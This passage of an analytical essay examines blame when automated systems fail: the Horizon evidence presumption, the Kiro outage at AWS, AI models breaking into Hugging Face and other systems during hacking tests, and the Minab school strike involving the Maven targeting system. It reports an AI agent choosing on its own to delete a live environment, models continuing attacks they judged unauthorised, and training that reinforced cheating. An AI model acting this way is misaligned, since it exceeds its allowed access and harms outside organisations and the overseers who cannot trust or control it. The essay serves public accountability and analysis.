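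Even so, if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had a reason to ask Fujitsu about faults before each trial. A witness who then gave a false assurance would have been lying in answer to a specific question. The presumption let prosecutors avoid the question until a defendant found evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

Under a stricter rule that made prosecutors prove the reliability of every device, defendants could hold up ordinary cases by challenging text messages or breathalyser readings. The ministry therefore suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs, and leaving out material that a device merely records. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result. Probable Futures, an academic project,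 wants prosecutors and software developers to carry the burden of proving reliability.

Reform has moved slowly. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and as of September 2026 the ministry had not published a response. In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. In March she proposed a milder scheme, under which courts would accept computer evidence if nobody could reasonably challenge it or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments.

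Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate. He pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. The bill became law in May as the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), without either amendment.

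The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) had no item on computer evidence on the agenda for its 12 June meeting. It signed amended rules, but the minutes do not describe their contents. Members agreed that the committee's rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption that computers work correctly is also part of the common law, so new rules may not be able to abolish it, though they could perhaps make prosecutors disclose known faults.

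### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, stopped working for 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon sells to other companies, change the system. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that can carry out a series of actions for its user. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

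Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and "not AI". The interruption had affected only a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one region, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

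Both accounts mention the engineer's permissions. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineer had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted anything.

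The word "coincidence" could mean that AI tools were so widely used that one was likely to be running when something broke. Managers had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. If agents made half of all changes to live systems and were as reliable as engineers, they would still be involved in about half of the outages that changes caused. One or two outages therefore cannot show that agents are more dangerous. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no counts of changes or failures that others could check.

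Amazon's "not AI" is a stronger claim, because it is true only if the agent's decision made no difference. That would be the case if the engineer had told Kiro to delete the environment, or would have deleted it by hand. But the *Financial Times* reported that the agent chose the deletion itself. If so, the permissions made the deletion possible, but it happened because of the agent's choice. A misconfigured role could lead to the same damage with any tool, but an ordinary tool deletes an environment only when somebody instructs it to.

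"User error" also leaves unclear which person erred. The engineer may have been careless in letting the agent work unsupervised. But someone else may have configured the role, and managers had allowed one person to change a live system without review. That lack of review was a latent condition, and Amazon was responsible for fixing it. The introduction of peer review does not show what part the AI played, because review would help to catch an engineer's carelessness as well as an agent's bad decision.

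The number of outages is also disputed. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* about at least two, calling them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it also said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. These statements are compatible if the incident happened elsewhere in the company.

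According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper reported in March 2026 on an internal Amazon briefing that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. It said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its own systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. This explanation is better than the December one because it at least includes the system that failed to contain the error.

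Amazon does not always blame people. It attributed a much larger outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software. But that software was part of Amazon's own infrastructure, and admitting the bug did not cast doubt on an AI agent it was trying to sell.

### AI models that left their tests

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Commentators quickly disagreed about whether to blame OpenAI or the models.

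Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, did not think the agent had gone "rogue", because the test was meant to measure hacking. He wrote that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". Researchers quoted by Scientific American also thought that OpenAI had isolated and monitored the test poorly, though one admitted that he did not know the details. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argued instead that people miss the point if they play down the incident as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue. A misaligned model acts in ways that conflict with its developers' intentions.

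Some critics suspected that talk of a rogue model suited OpenAI. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, one critic summarised the company's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame". Ahmed (2026) also argued that "going rogue" is a poor metaphor for the failings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had acted well beyond limits that somebody should have set.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), OpenAI blamed both its models and itself. It described the models' actions as misaligned, but also admitted that it had not run its monitors on these tests and that staff had seen warning signs in late May without an adequate response.

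The details count against Newport's claim that the models were only doing what they were asked to do in the test. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Others in the same environment refused to take part, so the poor isolation alone cannot explain what the models did.

Anthropic had a similar internal debate. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside contractor's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic at first called these closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

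By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its explanation. It still blamed the misconfiguration, but also found misaligned behaviour, which it described as recklessness and biased reasoning. Its researchers had rerun parts of the most serious incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

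Asking which changes would have prevented the harm is more useful than asking whether a human or a machine caused it. The companies' findings suggest several such changes.

| Change | Likely effect, according to the company |
|---|---|
| Isolate Anthropic's tests from the internet | The incidents would not have happened |
| Replace Mythos 5 with newer Claude models | In a simulated version, seriously harmful actions fall from about 80 to 30 per cent of runs |
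| Run OpenAI's current monitoring system | An alert reaches security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |
| Give OpenAI's models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT | The tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |

Better isolation would have stopped Anthropic's models whatever their tendencies, but a better-behaved model might also have stopped on its own, even with the connection open. A separate incident helps to show that the misconfiguration was not the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model still took unauthorised actions.

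Blaming the model does not clear the company either, because the company trained it. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which had become more common during a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the failure. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its own training and did not find one.

Both companies were assessing their own products, and each could draw a lesson that suited it. Anthropic, for example, cited its findings in support of the coordinated slowdown in AI development that it already favoured. Outside checks are therefore valuable. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research to investigate OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

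### Blame as a clue

People often blame an AI system even though it cannot be punished or make amends. Researchers have usually treated this as scapegoating that lets the responsible people escape blame. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they argue that investigators can use the public's blame as a "diagnostic signal" of where to look.

Killoran and Park distinguish complaints about automated systems by what they reveal. In the "ignorance" narrative, people say that they do not understand how a system reached its result, and its designers may have failed to make it transparent. In the "diminished control" narrative, people say that the system overruled them or left them no way to intervene, and the organisation using it may have given it too much authority. In the third, "condemnation", people say that a system did something that should never be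 allowed. Such complaints call for examining the rules governing the system's use as well as the technology.

Horizon illustrates their argument well, although they do not discuss it. Subpostmasters complained for years that they could not explain the shortfalls and had no way to investigate them. The Post Office treated this as an excuse. If it had counted the complaints and compared them with Fujitsu's fault records, it could have found the pattern long before the High Court did.

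The objection is that blaming a machine can satisfy the public before anyone looks further. A company can encourage this by apologising for its algorithm and promising an update, without naming the manager who ignored a warning. Killoran and Park answer that courts and institutions should use the blame only as a starting point and ask which people made which decisions. That works if somebody independent has the power to get the records, but an owner left to interpret the failure itself can choose the explanation that harms it least.

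Public blame is also an unreliable clue to the cause of a failure. It depends on whether people know that a machine was involved and on how the first reports describe the failure. After the 2021 Tesla crash near Houston, police announced that nobody had been driving, and anyone who followed the resulting blame would have looked for a software fault instead of a drunk driver. Killoran and Park's article, an opinion piece that draws on earlier studies, does not test whether their categories lead investigators to the right cause more often than an ordinary inquiry would.

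## What human approval was worth in automated targeting

UnitedHealth said that its algorithm only advised and that people made every decision. Militaries usually say the same about software that helps pick targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM) and so runs American operations in the Middle East, said it on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the American and Israeli war on Iran. AI tools helped his staff sift data in seconds, he said, but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

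He was probably right about who made the decisions. But a person's approval protects civilians only if that person can discover that the machine, or the file on the screen, is wrong.

### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide. He approved the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

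The official investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the mistake mainly to the crew. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. Fogarty thought this operator's equipment might have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected.

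Some later accounts give the machine a larger role. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and she names automation bias as a primary cause. Fogarty's official report does not support this. According to the report, a person identified the aircraft as an F-14, and the crew erred by departing from the machine's data.

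Critics of the display have a better case. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Somebody had to read it from a small panel of figures and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens. Some analysts add that the ship's network had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to another aircraft, which was descending. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about that other aircraft instead of the airliner.

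The substitution test counts somewhat against the crew. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, though his ship was not under fire. Rogers's approval was supposed to check his crew's identification, but nearly everything he knew about the aircraft came from them.

### Patriot and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software classified it as a ballistic missile.

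The British defence ministry's 2004 inquiry report on the loss of the Tornado described what the Patriot crew could check in the minute or so they had. They could query the aircraft electronically, but its transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one type of query. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery. Otherwise they had only their screen, which showed the output of the same radar and software that had made the mistake.

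The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had taught its operators to trust the software. The board credited Patriot with success against the Iraqi missiles it engaged. Relying on automation made some sense when Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles within minutes, but much less when the sky was full of allied aircraft.

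Officers reviewing the targets marked by Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly tried to check very little. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, even though the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

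If that error rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target was male could have caught only the errors in which Lavender had marked a woman.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the records of its use, so they cannot check Abraham's figures, which come from the officers, or the army's denial. The army and its critics agree that a person approved the strikes.

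### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, in the southern city of Minab. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to come and collect their children. Some parents had already arrived when the explosions began.

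Iranian officials first reported at least 175 dead, and state media later gave 168. The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger, and 26 of the 34 adults worked at the school. Airwars puts the full toll at between 157 and 168.

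Public evidence points strongly to an American missile. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school that day, and The New York Times (2026) reported that the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawks. Satellite images show that the school had looked like a school for years. It had once been part of the base, but a fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016. Workers removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The school had its own website, according to Military Times.

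The reason the building was on the target list is much less certain. Almost everything known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to news organisations. Their accounts agree on the main points, but several reporters may have spoken to the same people.

### A wrong entry in the database

According to these officials, the error began in a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. Each of its thousands of possible targets has a number and an agency responsible for updating the entry. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people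 updating it by hand. An automated replacement is years late.

The entry still described the school building as part of the naval base. In 2019 an analyst noticed the site had changed and wrote a note about it in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the target database. The people who later developed the targets never saw the note. An American official gave the Associated Press a similar account.

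NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That does not quite fit with a commercial image from 2018, which already showed the bright walls and a football pitch, because an image from 2019 should have shown them too. Either the picture was older or poorer than officials said, or it showed a playground that nobody recognised.

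The software that staff used to develop targets carried warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

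This is the most serious allegation against individual commanders because, if true, the system had warned them that the intelligence was unreliable. How serious it is depends on how many targets carried the same warning. Like the many alarms at Three Mile Island, a warning on hundreds of old entries would not have identified the one that mattered, but it would have been a reason to delay the whole list.

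The schedule made a delay unlikely. The New Indian Express reports that after diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Yet the United States had spent decades preparing target lists for a war with Iran, and a former defence official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the building had not already been on one. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is easier to excuse in troops responding to an attack than in planners working through prepared targets for an operation their own side chose to launch.

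The Pentagon had also cut the staff responsible for considering harm to civilians. NDTV puts the cut at about 90 per cent, leaving fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. Officials said no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, so a full team might not have looked at the school either.

Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at one of the affected offices, told the Associated Press on the record that the cuts stopped work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. He also said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date, which means the problem began before the cuts.

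### What the Maven Smart System did

The wrong entry then went into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an article for the Arms Control Association, that Maven can generate lists of targets, rank them and propose a unit and a weapon for each. A commander can then choose among the options by clicking on a screen. The system covers much of the "kill chain", the military's name for the steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result.

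Maven also contained Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the model's military uses. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but The New York Times reports that it did not directly create targets and instead helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

In September 2026 Bloomberg published the fullest account so far of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. They said the school was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff had relied on the software too much, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Why they expected this is unclear.

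Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Palantir may well be right that Maven worked as designed, but that would not contradict the officials' account that the staff relied on a check Maven did not perform. Such a misunderstanding is dangerous because it makes people less careful. A reviewer who thinks the software has already verified an old entry has less reason to look it up before moving on to the next target. Ford's drivers made a comparable mistake when they assumed that BlueCruise would correct a drift out of their lane.

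After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it has already found some anomalies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. So the kind of check the staff had imagined was technically possible. It could have caught the school only if it had access to the analyst's note, newer images or public maps.

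### Seventy-two seconds

Maven's main attraction is speed. Kevin Baker, who writes about technology and bureaucracy, reports in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* that about 2,000 people worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a later series of Army exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume of work. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour.

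In an hour, 20 people have 72,000 seconds between them, so if they make 1,000 decisions, each decision gets 72 seconds. This assumes that all 20 work without a pause and that only one person looks at each target. If five of them had to review every target, each would have about 14 seconds per target, which is less than the officers who used Lavender said they took.

Baker connects this pace with Minab. The school appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps, but he writes that nobody was going to search for it at a thousand decisions an hour. That rate was a goal from an exercise, though, and no public evidence shows that CENTCOM worked that fast in February. CENTCOM struck its first 1,000 targets over a day, after several days of preparation and with far more than 20 people. Even 20 people working around the clock that day would have had almost half an hour for each target, and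 checking an online map takes a few minutes.

Lack of time therefore explains only part of the failure. The reviewers also seem to have had no reason to doubt the file, and apparently nobody had told them to look outside it.

Baker's better evidence for the value of slowness comes from a study of the 2003 invasion by John Fyfe, an American lieutenant colonel. British and American officers took turns leading the shifts that approved urgent air strikes. The British worked under stricter rules and reviewed the risks again before approving a strike. Fyfe recorded no friendly-fire incidents and no significant damage to civilians on their shifts, and he credited British officers with stopping operations from moving too quickly many times. He did not randomize which shift handled which targets, and stricter rules may have ruled out the riskiest strikes before officers had to judge them. But in his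 account, the officers had the authority to refuse strikes and used it, which changed what happened.

### Five reviewers and one record

According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, "targeteers" who develop targets, lawyers and commanders all took part in targeting the school, and their confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. A three-star commander usually gives the final approval, but the Pentagon has not said who approved this target.

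Having many people review each target can protect strongly against error if their mistakes are independent. Suppose five people review each target and each misses one in ten of the wrong targets. With independent mistakes, the chance that all five miss a given wrong target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000.

If all five reviewers rely on the same wrong record, whatever misleads the first also misleads the other four. The last four reviews then add nothing, and the reviewers approve the wrong target one time in ten. If they only compare the target with the record, they approve the wrong target every time.

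On a list with 50 wrong targets, five independent reviewers would let one through about once in every 2,000 such lists. Reviewers who shared a source would let through an average of about five per list. Even a little dependence makes misses much more likely. If the reviewers share a source for only one wrong target in a hundred and work independently on the rest, the chance that all five miss a given wrong target is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about one in 1,000. That is about a hundred times the chance with full independence.

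These error rates are invented, but the dependence is real and older than AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had meant to propose a Yugoslav arms agency as a target. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. The State Department knew the embassy had moved, but the military's database of buildings still listed it at the old location.

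According to The New York Times, the military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Baker cites Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who later studied the case and found that each review had relied on the one before it. Lindsay calls this circular reporting and says it created an "illusion of multiple validations". On the night of the strike, an analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts about the target. When asked specifically about risks to civilians, the analyst could not name any, and the strike went ahead.

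The embassy case is a strong reason not to treat Minab as a new kind of failure. Software such as Maven can still make circular reporting worse, because it sends a wrong entry to every reviewer at once, in the same format as correct ones. Before Maven, operators had to compare eight or nine separate systems by hand. That was slow and produced errors of its own, but it gave them a chance to notice conflicts between the systems.

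### Four explanations

The public has heard four explanations for the strike since February.

| When | Explanation | Who gave it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Iran hit the school | President Donald Trump | Iran has no Tomahawks |
| Early March | AI picked the school | Commentators and critics | No evidence that software chose it unaided |
| 11 to 18 March | People erred, not AI | Unnamed officials and former officers | Leaves open why so many reviewers missed the error |
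| September | A cascade of failures, including overreliance on AI | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg | The Pentagon has not published its findings |

Trump's account changed several times. On 7 March he said Iran was responsible and that its munitions had "no accuracy whatsoever". Two days later he said he did not know enough about it. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

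Suspicion of AI grew partly because the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had become public just before the war, so reporters and politicians already had Claude in mind. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The questions were reasonable, and the Pentagon declined to answer them publicly.

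Baker argues that the attention to Claude was a distraction. He says the systems that matter in Maven are the older ones that detect objects and combine sensor data. Palantir added language models only in late 2024. He considers people's decisions to shorten the kill chain, to treat deliberation as delay and to go to war more important than the technology. He writes that calling Minab an "AI problem" gives the people who made those decisions "a place to hide".

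Later reports support his main point. None has blamed Claude for choosing the school, and every detailed account begins with a database entry that people failed to correct. But he separates the technology too sharply from the decisions about it. If the September account is right, what staff believed about Maven's AI affected how carefully they checked. Anyone trying to prevent another such strike would need to know both what the software did and who bought it.

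Within days, officials gave the opposite explanation, telling The New York Times on 11 March that the strike was unlikely to be the result of new technology and was probably a common human error in wartime. A week later Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information and a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

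That may be true of a system told to search the internet or compare old images with new ones. But Maven was running before the strike, and nobody has reported that it flagged a problem. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and human analysts 84 per cent. The figures are old and concern a different task, so they cannot show how well a newer system would check a list of buildings, but they make it hard to assume that the machine would have been the better reviewer.

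"Humans" is also a very broad answer. In Albergotti's article it covers thousands of people who spent decades collecting intelligence, just as the human share of nuclear plant failures covered everyone from designer to operator. It could mean the analyst who wrote the note in the wrong tool, the officials who never connected the tool to the database, the commanders who reportedly ignored warnings, or the leaders who set the date of the war, and each would call for a different remedy.

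The September explanation builds on the March finding about old data and adds reasons why nobody caught it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) had similarly argued in July that AI amplifies existing targeting failures and makes them part of the institution. This fits what officials have described better than either "AI did it" or "humans, not AI". It is still unclear how much difference Maven made. An up-to-date entry would have kept the school off the list whether or not planners used Maven. As the Belgrade case suggests, they might have bombed the school because of the old entry even without Maven, though perhaps not so early in a list of more than 1,000 targets.

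### Negligence, accident or war crime

Crootof wrote in April, before most of these details emerged, that the fault lay with the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and that blaming the technology would be a mistake. She does not think a human in the loop solves the problem, because people defer to machines and misread confusing displays. In her view the Pentagon already knew how to do better. A study of more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. From 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, but it eliminated their positions under Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary.

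The history of the database entry complicates her argument. The entry was already wrong when the programme began and still wrong when the cuts came, and the analyst's note went unread throughout. The programme may have prevented other strikes, and its staff might have prevented this one if asked to review the list in February. But the error persisted under several defence secretaries, and restoring the lost jobs would not by itself connect the analysts' tools to the target database.

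Criminal liability for a war crime generally requires a wilful act, and Crootof thinks it should. As a result, victims of wartime accidents usually have no legal claim to compensation, and armed forces have less reason to prevent them. She proposes a separate system to compensate civilians whether or not anyone committed a crime.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission judged the strike more harshly. In September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the city of Lamerd, where a second strike killed 22 people. The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

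The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

A commander who approved a target because every reviewer had confirmed it, and who had no sign that the record was old, made an honest mistake within a bad system. But one who saw a warning that the intelligence was years out of date and approved the strike to save time took a known risk with other people's lives. Cohen's unnamed sources describe something closer to the second case, but nobody has published the reported warnings or said who saw them. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at CENTCOM, told a panel in March that for any lethal strike "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", but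 the public does not know which commander that is in this case.

### The unpublished report

The Pentagon could settle many of these questions. In March it gave the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, according to members of Congress. Cohen reported in July that CENTCOM had kept the report since then and had let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved in the strike. Commanders who were still bombing Iran therefore could not learn from those interviews.

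Cohen's sources also said nobody had ordered the full intelligence review the DIA would normally carry out after such a strike. An American official disputed that this was improper. He said the investigation was meant to replace the review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed further examination.

In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the findings on the strike until after the elections on 3 November. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had happened.

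Congress is considering a provision that would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials have said the work has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says publicly that the investigation is still going on. The 30 days would not begin as long as it maintains that position.

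## Should a person decide each use of lethal force?

People approved the missiles that hit Flight 655 and the school in Minab, so requiring human approval did not prevent either strike. Militaries could respond by giving the people who approve strikes more time and better information, or by letting the weapon decide without approval.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. Some already exist. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. It also describes the Russian V2U, which reportedly uses AI to choose and attack targets even where its operators cannot reach it by radio.

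### Arkin's case for the machine

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear, anger, or desire for revenge. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait to find out whether an approaching car is a threat, where a frightened soldier might shoot.

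Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating them, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Arkin also designed software, called an "ethical governor", that checks each proposed shot against written rules and blocks any that breaks one.

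The survey shows how soldiers behave, but not that a robot would behave better. A robot that never panics may still mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle, and a governor that works perfectly will allow an attack on a school if its data describe the school as a barracks. The advantages Arkin describes also matter most where soldiers are in danger, such as at a checkpoint. Nobody has blamed fear or anger for the mistake at Minab, which began with an old database entry.

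Arkin himself supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet his standard. But machines could one day make fewer fatal mistakes than people, and an argument that applies only to bad machines will no longer hold once they improve. Each argument for a human decision should therefore be tested against a machine more accurate than any soldier.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), the campaign group Human Rights Watch argued that these rules require understanding people's intentions and circumstances, which machines cannot do, so people must decide whether to use lethal force.

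Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might recognise her as a worried parent, while a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. The UN human rights office still doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

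The claim that machines lack the necessary understanding depends on the state of technology, and it has weakened since 2012. AI models can now often tell a toy from a rifle in a clear photograph, though battlefield images are rarely clear and an enemy will try to fool the software. Whether someone is a combatant is usually a matter of fact, so testers can measure how often people and machines get it wrong. If machines made fewer mistakes than people in realistic tests, this part of the argument would fail.

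Proportionality is harder to test because testers have no set of correct answers to check a machine's judgments against. Suppose that destroying an ammunition depot would probably kill three civilians. A machine might estimate that number better than any officer, but whether the deaths are excessive depends on how much the depot matters to the campaign and how much weight a civilian's life should have against it.

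The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied to Human Rights Watch in 2013 that a commander can make such judgements before launching the weapon. The commander might forbid any attack likely to kill a civilian, or use the weapon only in open desert or far out at sea. So even with a more accurate machine, a person must still decide how much civilian harm a target is worth. That person does not have to approve each shot, but the decision goes out of date, because a road that was empty at dawn may be full of people going to market two hours later.

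### Killing without deliberation

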